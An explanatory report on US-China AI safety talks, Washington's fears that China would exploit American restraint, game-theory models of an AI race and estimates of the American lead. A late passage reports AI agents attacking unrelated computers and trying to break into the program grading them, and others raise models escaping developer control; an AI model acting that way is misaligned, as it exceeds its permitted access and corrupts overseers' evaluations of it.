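# American fears that China would exploit an AI safety agreement

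## What the two governments have discussed, and what Washington is afraid of

American and Chinese companies build most frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Since 2024 the two governments have met occasionally to discuss its risks. By early December 2026 the talks had produced a channel for reporting incidents, a plan to exchange information about testing and a spoken understanding about military decisions. Neither country had accepted a limit on how fast it develops AI.

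Many people in Washington oppose an AI safety agreement with China because they believe it would bind the United States and leave China free to gain. This belief combines at least four separate concerns. One politician may be willing to slow American companies down, and only doubt that anyone could check whether Chinese companies had slowed down too. Another may have no view on speed but not want Chinese engineers in the room. Evidence that Chinese compliance could be checked would reassure the first politician but not the second.

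Much of the quarrel is about compute, the chips and computing time that companies use to train and run AI models. The most sought-after chips come from the American company Nvidia, and the US government restricts China's access to them through export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools. Washington first imposed such controls on advanced chips in 2022, according to Anews' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026), and later extended them to some purchases that Chinese companies made through affiliates abroad. Chinese companies could still rent time on restricted chips in a third country's data centres, and in November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to stop this as well. The controls protect what Americans call the lead, which is how far their models are ahead of Chinese ones, usually given in months.

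The safety talks run alongside an American effort to hold China back, and both governments know this. On 4 December a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, complained of a "technological iron curtain". Anews reports that China's government has proposed its own export controls on Chinese AI tools that can hack and were trained using sensitive data.

Experts from the two countries also meet unofficially, in what diplomats call Track II dialogue. They can try out ideas their governments are not ready to discuss, but they cannot commit their governments to anything.

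### The official talks so far

The Biden administration met Chinese officials once to discuss AI, in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two countries' leaders met much more often in 2026, when Donald Trump and Xi held talks in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, with a fourth meeting due in Miami in December.

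Trade dominated the Beijing summit, which produced a Board of Trade. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* attributes an agreement to improve communication on AI risks to the May and September meetings together. The concrete steps all date from September.

The first of these steps came out of the trade talks. On 24 September, with Xi already in the United States, a spokesman for China's commerce ministry announced that the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI during the eighth round of their economic and trade consultations, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. It was the first under that mechanism, so the count excludes the Geneva talks. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent chaired the talks, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a short Taiwanese news item. The forum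 matters because the officials who discuss AI accidents also bargain over tariffs, and the dispute over chips is closely tied to those negotiations.

The summit then established the AI dialogue in its own right, though the two governments call it by different names. *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, describes a dialogue on AI to exchange views on "risks and benefits", with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House announced the same two things but called the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026). Super intelligence, or SI, is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. The White House also claimed that the two leaders had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump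 and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but Xinhua's bulletin uses only "AI". The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, which ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) lists alongside the AI channel.

Bessent gave more detail on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He expected the two sides to exchange "best practices" for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, and for keeping human judgement in command of the technology. He also confirmed the direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, but urged his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries. His tone reflects Trump's reluctance to add guardrails. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026),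 which quotes the prepared text of the speech, reports that Trump expressed this reluctance when he agreed to the alert system in September, saying he wanted to preserve American leadership.

How the channel would work is still unclear. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted a week after the speech that neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would follow an alert. Deciding what should trigger an alert is also difficult. Most people would consider it serious if a model helped a criminal gang break into a hospital's computers or if a model slipped out of its developer's control, but a government might report the first incident and hide the second out of embarrassment.

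Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the Commerce Department announced its new limits on rented computing power. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two leaders had agreed that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". He counted this among the trip's main achievements, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

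It is hard to tell how much the two governments agreed on. According to Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. That wording could include military systems but does not name them. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting also names no limits on military systems. The same report raises the question of whether a commander could approve an operation as a whole or would have to confirm every strike, which the American side has left open. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. For now, the understanding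 is best read as a general sentiment that both governments share, to which the American side has added its own interpretation.

The exchange due by November was still to come on 24 November. A caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary by Gilad Abiri on what the two countries should discuss next, gave the month but no day. UDN had given the date as 27 November and described several rounds of preparation, online and in person, over the agenda and the list of participants. No other outlet seems to have confirmed the date. On 4 December it was still not publicly clear whether the delegations had met, who had attended or what they had settled. A delay would not necessarily mean a breakdown, since by UDN's account the two sides had promised only to meet again within the fourth quarter, and Trump and Xi were due to meet in Miami in mid-December anyway.

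### From a hotline to a pause

People who argue about "an agreement with China" often have different agreements in mind. The possibilities range from a telephone line to a complete stop, and they can be ordered by how much restraint each would require, meaning the limits a state or company accepts on how it builds, tests or uses AI.

| Agreement | What each side would do | Position in early December 2026 |
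|---|---|---|
| Hotline | Warn the other side of serious AI incidents | Agreed in September; no public procedures |
| Exchange of testing methods | Explain how its experts examine models before release | Bessent expects it from the SI Dialogue |
| Common testing standards | Make its developers pass the same tests before release | No announced talks |
| Limits on dangerous uses | Keep AI out of certain tasks, such as launching a major attack alone | Spoken understanding in Shenzhen, by the American account |
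| Speed limits | Hold the growth of AI capabilities below an agreed rate | Outside the official talks |
| Mutual pause | Stop developing more capable models for a time | Outside the official talks |

A hotline doesn't slow AI development in either country, so it cannot make the United States lose its lead. It also requires very little trust, because if Chinese officials don't report an accident, the United States is no worse off than it would be without the hotline. An alert has to describe what went wrong, which could reveal something about the model, but a careful government can decide how much to include.

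An exchange of testing methods makes the worry about technology serious, while the worry about the lead stays small. Testers need realistic break-ins for a model to attempt in order to find out whether it can break into computer networks. They also need to know how to draw out abilities that the model does not show at first. A foreign laboratory could use some of that knowledge to build its own models or attack someone else's computers. How much an exchange would give away depends on what the experts bring, including whether they hand over the tests themselves or only discuss how to organise them.

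Common standards would be the first real restraint, because required testing delays releases. If American companies ran the tests honestly and Chinese companies only filled in the forms, only the American companies would be delayed. The delay might be weeks for each model, which is small compared with a lead of many months but more significant if the lead is short. Abiri also recommends this step in Caixin, arguing that once the two governments have agreed to talk about risks, they should discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

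Limits on dangerous uses look more ambitious than common standards, but in one respect they are easier to accept because they leave development alone. Companies in both countries could go on training models as fast as they liked. Bessent stressed this after Shenzhen, insisting to CNBC that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". But compliance is hard to verify, because a command system that waits for an officer's approval looks the same from the outside as one that does not. Americans who distrust the Chinese military will therefore give such a promise little weight. They may expect it to change nothing, without thinking that China gains anything from signing it.

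Speed limits and pauses raise all the fears at once. Supporters of a speed limit call it pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. If both countries kept to a pause, the American lead would stay roughly where it was, at least in the models themselves. The danger to the lead comes from one side cheating, or from what each side has prepared for when the pause ends. Verification (checking that the other party is keeping the agreement) therefore matters far more than it does for a hotline. But verification can revive the worry about technology, since an inspector searching a data centre for a forbidden training run may see other things there. A pause in training new models would also leave every existing model in use, in surveillance systems as well as in hospitals.

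So an objection to one of these agreements may not apply to another. The concern that a pause would let China catch up, for example, is not a reason to oppose an incident channel. Likewise, a hotline that worked perfectly for ten years would not show that China could be trusted with a pause, because a government gives up so little by answering a hotline that it would do so even if it planned to cheat on everything else.

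### Who is afraid of what

Trump is the most prominent opponent of slowing down. On the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, he told leaders at the Asia-Pacific summit that SI was "almost completely good" with "some bad elements" to manage, then said, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation". The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports these remarks alongside Xi's position. In July Xi had told a conference in Shanghai that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country", and he has since proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies. Many governments will see this as an offer of help, but Americans who already suspect Beijing will see a plan to erase the US lead, and Trump's use of the word "globalist" suggests that he sees it that way too.

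Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House of Representatives, has also come out against slowing down, while seventeen Democratic senators have signed a letter asking for a verifiable agreement with China and for the government to consider a mutual pause. Opinion on a pause therefore does divide partly by party. But by insisting on verification, the senators accept that China's signature alone would not be enough. They and many of their opponents share a fear of cheating, but disagree about whether inspectors and technology can address that fear.

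Other divisions do not follow party lines. The export controls on advanced chips began under Biden, a Democrat, and a Republican administration has just tightened them. Both presidents have also pursued talks, Biden through the Geneva meeting and Trump through the SI Dialogue. Within Trump's cabinet, Bessent spoke of differences between the Treasury and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, over restrictions on AI chips, then played them down in his CNBC interview.

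Bessent leads the talks for the United States, but AsiaOne reports that in the same interview he argued that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models already in use for cyberattacks. On this view the lead is a safety measure, and any agreement that shortened it would make Americans less safe even if both sides kept their word. The seventeen senators evidently think that some of the danger would remain even if America kept its lead. Even a perfect inspection system would not resolve this disagreement, because it is about where the threat comes from.

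Chip smuggling is a more recent and more concrete source of the worry about technology. On 3 December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, appeared before a congressional hearing into allegations that Nvidia had itself smuggled chips into China. He said that, to his regret, he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips, Anews reports. Smuggling makes it easier to believe that China will take what it can from any opening, even though it is no evidence that Chinese negotiators would misuse a meeting about safety tests. The next round of talks will have to contend with this suspicion.

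People in Washington are afraid of four things. If the United States holds back, China may catch up or pull ahead. Americans who discuss safety with Chinese officials and engineers may give away technology that China could not otherwise get. If China signs an agreement, there may be no way to tell whether it is complying. Whatever China signs, its military and police may keep using AI as they did before.

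## How one side can gain from the other's restraint

Exploitation means gaining an advantage because the other side keeps a commitment or takes part in talks. If Chinese engineers learned something valuable at a meeting about safety tests, China would gain from the talks alone. The other fears mostly concern what happens once the United States has accepted a limit and American companies are keeping to it. China can then hold back too or press on, and Americans have to decide what to do without knowing which China will choose.

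### Breakout and covert cheating

China could exploit American restraint through breakout or covert cheating. In a breakout, it would openly leave an agreement and race ahead while the others were still adjusting, as Japan did when it abandoned the Washington Naval Treaty in the 1930s. If it cheated covertly, it would stay in the agreement while violating it, as the Soviet Union did with the Biological Weapons Convention.

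A defence against breakout may do little against covert cheating. Once a country announces that it is leaving the agreement, inspectors are of limited use, and how fast the United States could resume development matters more. That speed depends on whether American companies kept their chips, staff and plans ready during the pause. But this readiness doesn't help against a secret programme until someone discovers the programme.

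In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that a country a few months behind might stay behind permanently, so each side would be tempted to race ahead and afraid that the other would do so first. He concluded that such a breakout "is too easy". Hunter Ash, another opponent of a treaty, worries about secrecy. He argues that a country can still fire back after a nuclear attack, but cannot suddenly build its own superintelligence after discovering that a rival has finished one. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, quotes both men to disagree with them.

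Aschenbrenner and Ash both assume that a short head start would be decisive. If the United States could catch up within a year without serious harm, Chinese cheating would set it back but not defeat it.

### Two countries, two choices

Game theorists study decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. They reduce this problem to two players, the United States and China, each of which either restrains itself or races. That gives four possible outcomes, and the theorists' advice to each country depends on how that country ranks them.

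If the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, each country does best by racing, whatever the other does. The United States does better by pulling ahead if China restrains itself, and by keeping up if China races. The same is true for China, so both race, although both would prefer that neither did. Trust doesn't solve a prisoner's dilemma played only once, because a country that was certain of its rival's restraint would still race. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, trace the game to the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who devised it in 1950 at RAND, an American research organisation.

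In an assurance game, each country likes mutual restraint best but dreads restraining itself alone. The game is also called the stag hunt, after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers stag, so none has a reason to leave unless he expects someone else to. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, points out that this expectation arises easily. A hunter may suspect that another has misunderstood the plan, cannot resist a rabbit, or doubts that a third will stay. If he voices this suspicion, the others become more likely to leave too.

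The two governments may face different games over different agreements. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of strategic scenarios for testing AI models, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. By that classification, common testing standards should be easier to agree on than a limit on how fast capabilities advance. Boris Babic and Brian Wong argued in Fortune (2026) that global AI competition as a whole looks more like a stag hunt, because both countries would gain from avoiding mistakes such as overestimating each other's threat. Those gains are real, but they don't show that the competition is a stag hunt, since both players would also gain from cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma. Which game it is depends on whether a country would still rather race if it knew that the other had stopped.

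The outcome that makes restraint attractive is also easy to overlook. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum covered the cases in which only Britain built one, only Russia did, or both did, and it favoured building. It left out the case in which neither did. People who say "if we don't build it, China will" leave out the same possibility.

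### A worked example

The payoffs below are illustrative. They show how good each outcome would be for the United States, and a higher number is better.

| | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains itself** | 4 | 0 |
| **United States races** | 3 | 2 |

This is an assurance game. If China restrains itself, the United States prefers to do the same (a payoff of 4 rather than 3), and if China races, the United States prefers to race (2 rather than 0).

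Let q be the chance that China restrains itself. If the United States restrains itself too, it gets 4 with probability q and nothing otherwise, so its expected payoff is 4q. If it races, it gets 3 with probability q and 2 otherwise, so its expected payoff is 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q. Restraint is therefore better only when 4q is greater than 2 + q, or when q is greater than 2/3. An American official who puts the chance of Chinese restraint at 60 per cent should still choose to race, even though mutual restraint is the outcome he wants most.

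Now suppose the United States would catch any cheating early enough for American companies to resume work before losing much. Restraint while China races might then be worth 1.5 instead of 0. The expected payoff of restraint would be 4q + 1.5(1 − q), which is higher than the payoff of racing when q exceeds 1/3. The official who put the chance at 60 per cent should now choose restraint, although he trusts China no more than before.

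If the payoff from racing alone rose to 5, the United States would prefer racing alone to mutual restraint, and the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. Restraint would be the better choice only if 4q were greater than 2 + 3q, which is impossible because q would have to exceed 2 and a probability can't exceed 1. Even if early detection raised the worst payoff to 1.5, racing would still be better at every value of q.

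Making defeat worse has a milder effect than making victory more valuable. Suppose that racing alone is worth 3 again, but that restraining alone is worth −4, because Chinese dominance would be a disaster. The United States would still like mutual restraint best, but it would need to be more than 6/7 (about 86 per cent) sure that China would show restraint too.

China faces a similar calculation, with its own doubts about American companies. Detecting cheating limits the damage to the country that kept its word and reduces what the other country can expect to gain. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, makes a similar point based on her years in the international effort against money laundering. She considers perfect verification impossible and wants cheating to be easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, that complying becomes the sensible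 choice for both governments.

### What "China would exploit us" means

Someone who says that China would exploit an agreement is making three claims, about China's conduct (q in the example), detection (the payoff for restraining alone) and the size of the prize (the payoff for racing alone). They can be right about one and wrong about the others.

The claim that China would exploit American restraint is the hardest to settle from the outside. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), only Washington appears to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence. If that is right, Americans may be underestimating the chance that China would also hold back. But a government with no plan to race might still try to get ahead if its rival stopped.

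Jervis describes how much harm a state can do by overestimating or underestimating the threat from another. Between the world wars, France saw Germany as more of a threat than Britain did. French suspicion may have fed hostility in the 1920s, while Britain's later belief that Hitler had only limited grievances helped to destroy Europe.

The claim about detection depends partly on how much cheating a country can survive. Jervis thinks the strongest driver of arms races is the fear of being the only one to hold back. A state that can absorb some cheating has time to see what its rival does. Americans argued about this when considering a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States was strong enough to remain safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead, while supporters thought a Soviet bomb would make catastrophe all but certain.

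Jervis also suggests breaking a large bargain into small ones, so that neither side loses much if the other cheats. In his account, inspection can also help by relieving immediate worries and giving warning of danger, though it cannot guarantee that a peaceful government will stay peaceful.

American leaders make very strong claims about the value of winning the AI race. Aditya Sinha, in a September 2026 column for The New Indian Express, quotes Trump as saying "Whoever wins AI, wins" and Bessent as saying of a Chinese lead that "nothing else would matter". People who believe this see more to gain from racing alone and more to lose from restraining alone. If Chinese leaders share the belief, q falls as well, because they would be just as tempted to race. An American who believes the winner takes everything therefore has good reason to doubt Chinese restraint, even if he thinks Chinese leaders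 are no less honest than his own.

### The model from Leuven

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a May 2026 preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, uses a more detailed version of the game to examine when a moratorium would serve a state's own interest. Most of the authors are philosophers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university. Two are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely. The paper has not been peer reviewed.

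The authors study artificial superintelligence, by which they mean an AI system that greatly exceeds humans at virtually all economically relevant work. This is much narrower than the Trump administration's use of SI. Four parameters describe the contest:

- The capability gap is how far the front-runner is ahead of the laggard.
- The winner's advantage runs from 0, where winning brings no advantage over the loser, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
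- The cost of losing control falls on both countries. The authors measure it against the value of winning safely, which they set at 1, and allow it to be much larger.
- Technological uncertainty is how unsure the countries are about whether anyone can build superintelligence and what it would take.

The authors assume that a country that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, while one that pauses and wins has none. They chose 15 per cent after looking at surveys of AI researchers, in which between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. Their "pause" slows a country down but leaves it in the contest, so even when both countries pause, one of them eventually wins safely. The results therefore apply more to pacing than to a permanent ban.

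Depending on the parameters, the countries end up in one of four worlds. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Preemption, both race, even if they expect it to end badly. In Trust, which is a stag hunt, both would like to pause but each fears that the other will not. In Subversion, the front-runner pauses and the laggard takes advantage by racing.

In the paper's model, two evenly matched countries that choose the same policy each have a 50 per cent chance of winning. If one races while the other pauses, the racer's chance rises to about 82 per cent, at the lower of the two levels of uncertainty mapped in the paper. When the winner takes everything, a country gains by racing while the other pauses unless losing control is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning safely is good. Above that threshold, a mutual pause can hold if each country expects the other to keep it. Above about 8.9, each country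 should pause even if the other races. If the winner's advantage is 0.7 instead of 1, the threshold for a mutual pause falls to about 0.8.

The meaning of these numbers depends on how bad people think defeat would be. When the winner takes everything, the model assigns a value of zero to a safe defeat. An American who thinks Chinese supremacy would be almost as bad as human extinction must therefore put the extra harm from losing control close to zero, and in the model that person's best choice is to race. Someone who thinks Chinese supremacy would be bad but survivable may put the extra harm much higher. The two could therefore disagree about a pause even if they agreed about every technical risk.

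A substantial American lead makes Subversion possible. Suppose the front-runner would have an 88 per cent chance of winning if both countries followed the same policy. With the other settings unchanged, the front-runner should pause whatever the laggard does once the cost of losing control exceeds about 1.4. The laggard should keep racing against a pausing front-runner until the cost reaches about 3.6. Between these two values, the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent by racing while the front-runner pauses.

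In a column in The New Indian Express, Sinha uses this result against Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who asks the United States in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to slow down and to tighten chip controls on China. Sinha objects that in the model Subversion ends when the laggard becomes more afraid of catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. The formulas support his objection, since a wider lead makes the laggard harder to persuade. But Amodei could reply that, by the same formulas, if the front-runner's chance in an even contest were 99 per cent, a laggard that raced alone would still win only about 4 per cent of the time. The United States could perhaps tolerate that risk if its lead were that large.

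Roussel and colleagues also argue that a stable moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite open letters, opinion polls, Biden's executive order on AI safety and new government safety institutes. Most of this evidence comes from Western countries in 2023 and 2024, so it reveals little about what Chinese leaders believe. Trump has since revoked Biden's order. In *The Selfish Moratorium*, their plain-language essay about the paper, they accept that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect racing to bring more benefit than harm.

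### When the danger outweighs the prize

Abraham and colleagues reach a similar result with a simpler model of the race to artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which they define as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Racing alone improves a country's chance of being first, which is worth more than being second. If racing alone adds more expected value than the shared risk takes away, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. If the risk takes away more, mutual restraint can hold. For example, suppose being first is worth 10 more than being second, and racing against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 80 per cent. Racing then adds 3 in expected value, so restraint is possible if the shared risk takes away more than 3.

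The Leuven and RAND models differ on what a country should do once the other is already racing. In RAND's model, one racing country creates all of the danger, so a second adds none and should always race too. In the Leuven model, the danger depends on how careful the winner is, so a country that pauses alone can make a catastrophe less likely. American advocates of unilateral restraint need something like the Leuven assumption to be true.

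Countries that deal with each other repeatedly can also punish cheating in the next round, which often makes cooperation easier. Abraham and colleagues think that this works less well for AGI, because there would be no next round after it arrives. Punishment can still deter cheating if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, steady development brings enough rewards in the meantime, and each country can tell when the other has cheated.

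According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, the worse a catastrophe would be, the less likely it needs to be for restraint to make sense. If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10 per cent chance of losing control is enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. The essay adds that this threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose to China, and uses the point to answer Ash. This is only a partial answer, because the prospect of a terrible defeat means Americans need much more assurance before they stop, even though it doesn't turn the game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

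A shared fear of disaster does not remove every opportunity for exploitation. Jervis describes a third game, Chicken, in which each player would most like to race alone but regards mutual racing as the worst outcome. Each therefore tries to convince the other that it will never back down. If the Chinese government seemed less afraid of catastrophe than Washington, it could use that difference to demand concessions.

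### When beating China matters more than doing well

The payoffs so far measure how well the United States does, but not whether China does better. Joseph Grieco's *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) defends the realist view that states pay close attention to this comparison. In a passage that Lieshout quotes, Grieco writes that a state will refuse or leave an arrangement if it expects its partners to gain relatively more, even if it would benefit greatly itself. An American who thinks this way might reject an agreement that made both countries safer but cut the American lead in half.

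The worked example can include this concern. Suppose that China has the same payoffs as the United States, and that the United States adds one fifth of its margin over China to its own payoff. The margin is zero when both countries make the same choice and 3 points in the racer's favour when only one races. For restraint to be its better choice, the United States must now be 87 per cent sure that China will also show restraint, up from 67 per cent. If it gives the margin a weight of more than one third, racing is the better choice however sure it is of Chinese restraint, and the stag hunt has become a prisoner's dilemma.

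Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepts that relative gains make cooperation between two states harder. He argues that they matter much less when the original game is not a prisoner's dilemma, and less still when there are more than two competitors. The example fits the first part of his argument, because the game remains a stag hunt when each side cares only a little about the margin. The second part is less reassuring here, because there are only two main competitors. But an official who cared only about the margin would be indifferent to a catastrophe that ruined both countries equally, and it is hard to believe many people in Washington hold that view.

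### What two-player models leave out

Most of these models offer only two choices, but a government that fears losing could also try to damage its rival's projects. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) includes sabotage in a model of the United States and China. In a single round, both countries sabotage each other, although cooperation would bring the most economic growth. When Root adds shared risks to human survival to the model, he finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

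Treating each country as a single player also leaves out companies. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments guide how their companies develop AI. But American companies compete with one another as well as with China, and they can influence Washington's choice. Sinha's column in The New Indian Express attributes the August 2026 collapse of a proposed industry self-regulator to phone calls that the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI made to Trump. Elections also create what scholars call a commitment problem, because a president cannot be sure that the next one will keep his promises.

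Third countries could make an agreement harder or easier. Roussel and colleagues expect additional competitors to make a moratorium less attractive, since any of them might race while the others paused. But by Snidal's argument, more competitors would make the United States less concerned about its lead over China. Third countries also have their own interests, and Sinha points out that measures to slow China would also slow India.

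All these models count an AI that neither country controls only as a loss, not as something that might act for itself. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that AI itself could win the race. AI agents have already acted against their developer's wishes on a small scale. In July 2026, according to The New Indian Express, agents built by OpenAI attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that was grading them. People who fear exploitation assume that a country that cheats will keep what it wins. If China raced alone and lost control of the AI it built, the United States would suffer despite its restraint, but China would have gained nothing from cheating.

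## The fear that restraint would give away the American lead

Most American opponents of a slowdown begin their argument with the country's lead over China in AI. David Sacks, Trump's former chief AI adviser, has said that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead" and that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, an edited podcast episode. If he is right, even a brief slowdown would give up a significant part of that lead.

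His argument works only if American models are ahead, restraint would shrink their lead, and a smaller lead would do serious harm. Someone could agree that American models are ahead but doubt that a slowdown would help China much, because Chinese companies learn so much from American ones. Someone else could expect China to catch up and still ask what harm would follow.

### How far ahead American models are

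Shortly before the Beijing summit in May 2026, Chris McGuire put the American lead at eight months in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. He led US-China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council and now works at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models from both countries, gave the same figure that month after testing V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek (CAISI 2026).

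CAISI uses a method from school exams, treating each model as a student and each test task as a question. It estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from all the results together. The chance that a model solves a task is σ(θ − δ), where θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty and σ is a function that turns the difference into a probability. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half. V4 Pro's estimated ability was close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5, which was about eight months older.

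An eight-month gap can mean a large difference in ability. On CAISI's scale, a model that scores 200 points higher has roughly triple the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800, while GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro only about two months behind. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results and included two that were not public, which makes its estimate harder to distort by training a model on the answers. But CAISI belongs to one of the two competing governments. In *China is falling behind in the AI race*, The Decoder suspects it of having a political agenda and points to an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, in which the gap stays roughly constant instead of widening as it does in CAISI's chart.

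Other measurements followed. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared another Chinese model with older American ones. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported an estimate from the UK AI Security Institute's study of leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cited an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) covered a Bloomberg Intelligence report that used scores on LiveBench, a public test.

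| Measurement | What it compares | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro with older American models, in five fields | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 with older American models | About 6 months overall, 4 in hacking (from release dates) |
| UK AI Security Institute, in NDTV | Leading open-weight models with older closed ones | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, in Tom's Hardware | GLM 5.3 with Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |
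| Bloomberg Intelligence, in The Business Times | Best Chinese and American LiveBench scores | 3 per cent |

The estimates in months are fairly close, given that they use different models and tests. Bloomberg Intelligence's 3 per cent is the gap between two scores, 81.1 for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and 83.4 for Anthropic's best model. This is consistent with the estimates in months, because two models can both do well on most of a test and still differ greatly on harder work. In CAISI's May evaluation, V4 Pro solved 97 per cent of one set of competition maths problems and GPT-5.5 solved all of them, but V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent on rewriting programs in another programming language.

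The measured gap between Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and the best American models depends heavily on the test. In July it ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index, but newer American models had pushed it down to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Soon after its release, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested how well it could turn software flaws into working attacks. Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code, the most serious outcome, in any of the 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

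It is less clear whether the lead is growing. The UK institute's earlier estimate for open-weight models was six to ten months, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, so by that measure China has gained ground. Tom's Hardware expects the gap to reach nine months as American restrictions take effect. When progress speeds up, a lead measured in months can also shrink even if the difference in ability stays the same. McGuire says that AI capabilities double every four months, which makes an eight-month lead a fourfold difference. If they doubled every three months, the same fourfold difference would be a six-month lead.

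All of these comparisons also depend on which models testers can use. American companies have stronger models that they have not released, and Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay on competition with China, notes that Chinese companies are starting to withhold their best models too.

The American lead in compute is much larger. McGuire expects China to produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. Anthropic cites an analysis in which the Chinese company Huawei produces 4 per cent as much as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. 80,000 Hours puts total American computing power at about 16 times China's. This gap is smaller than the one in production, probably because Chinese companies also use many American chips. Anthropic also cites an estimate that the American advantage would be about elevenfold if Washington tightened its controls. Tighter controls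 should not leave the advantage smaller than it is today, so either at least one of these figures is wrong or they measure different things.

One might expect China to trail the United States by more than half a year, even if it had a tenth of America's compute. Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee that compute was the only important resource in which China meaningfully lagged. Talented engineers explain some of China's success, but Chinese companies also have access to American models, which affects how much of its lead the United States would lose by slowing down.

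### How much of the lead a slowdown would cost

Suppose American companies work at half their normal pace for a year while Chinese companies continue at full pace. American models would make six months' worth of normal progress and Chinese models twelve, so an eight-month American lead would shrink to two months. More generally, if American companies work at a fraction s of their normal pace for T months and Chinese companies do not slow down, the lead shrinks by (1 − s)T months.

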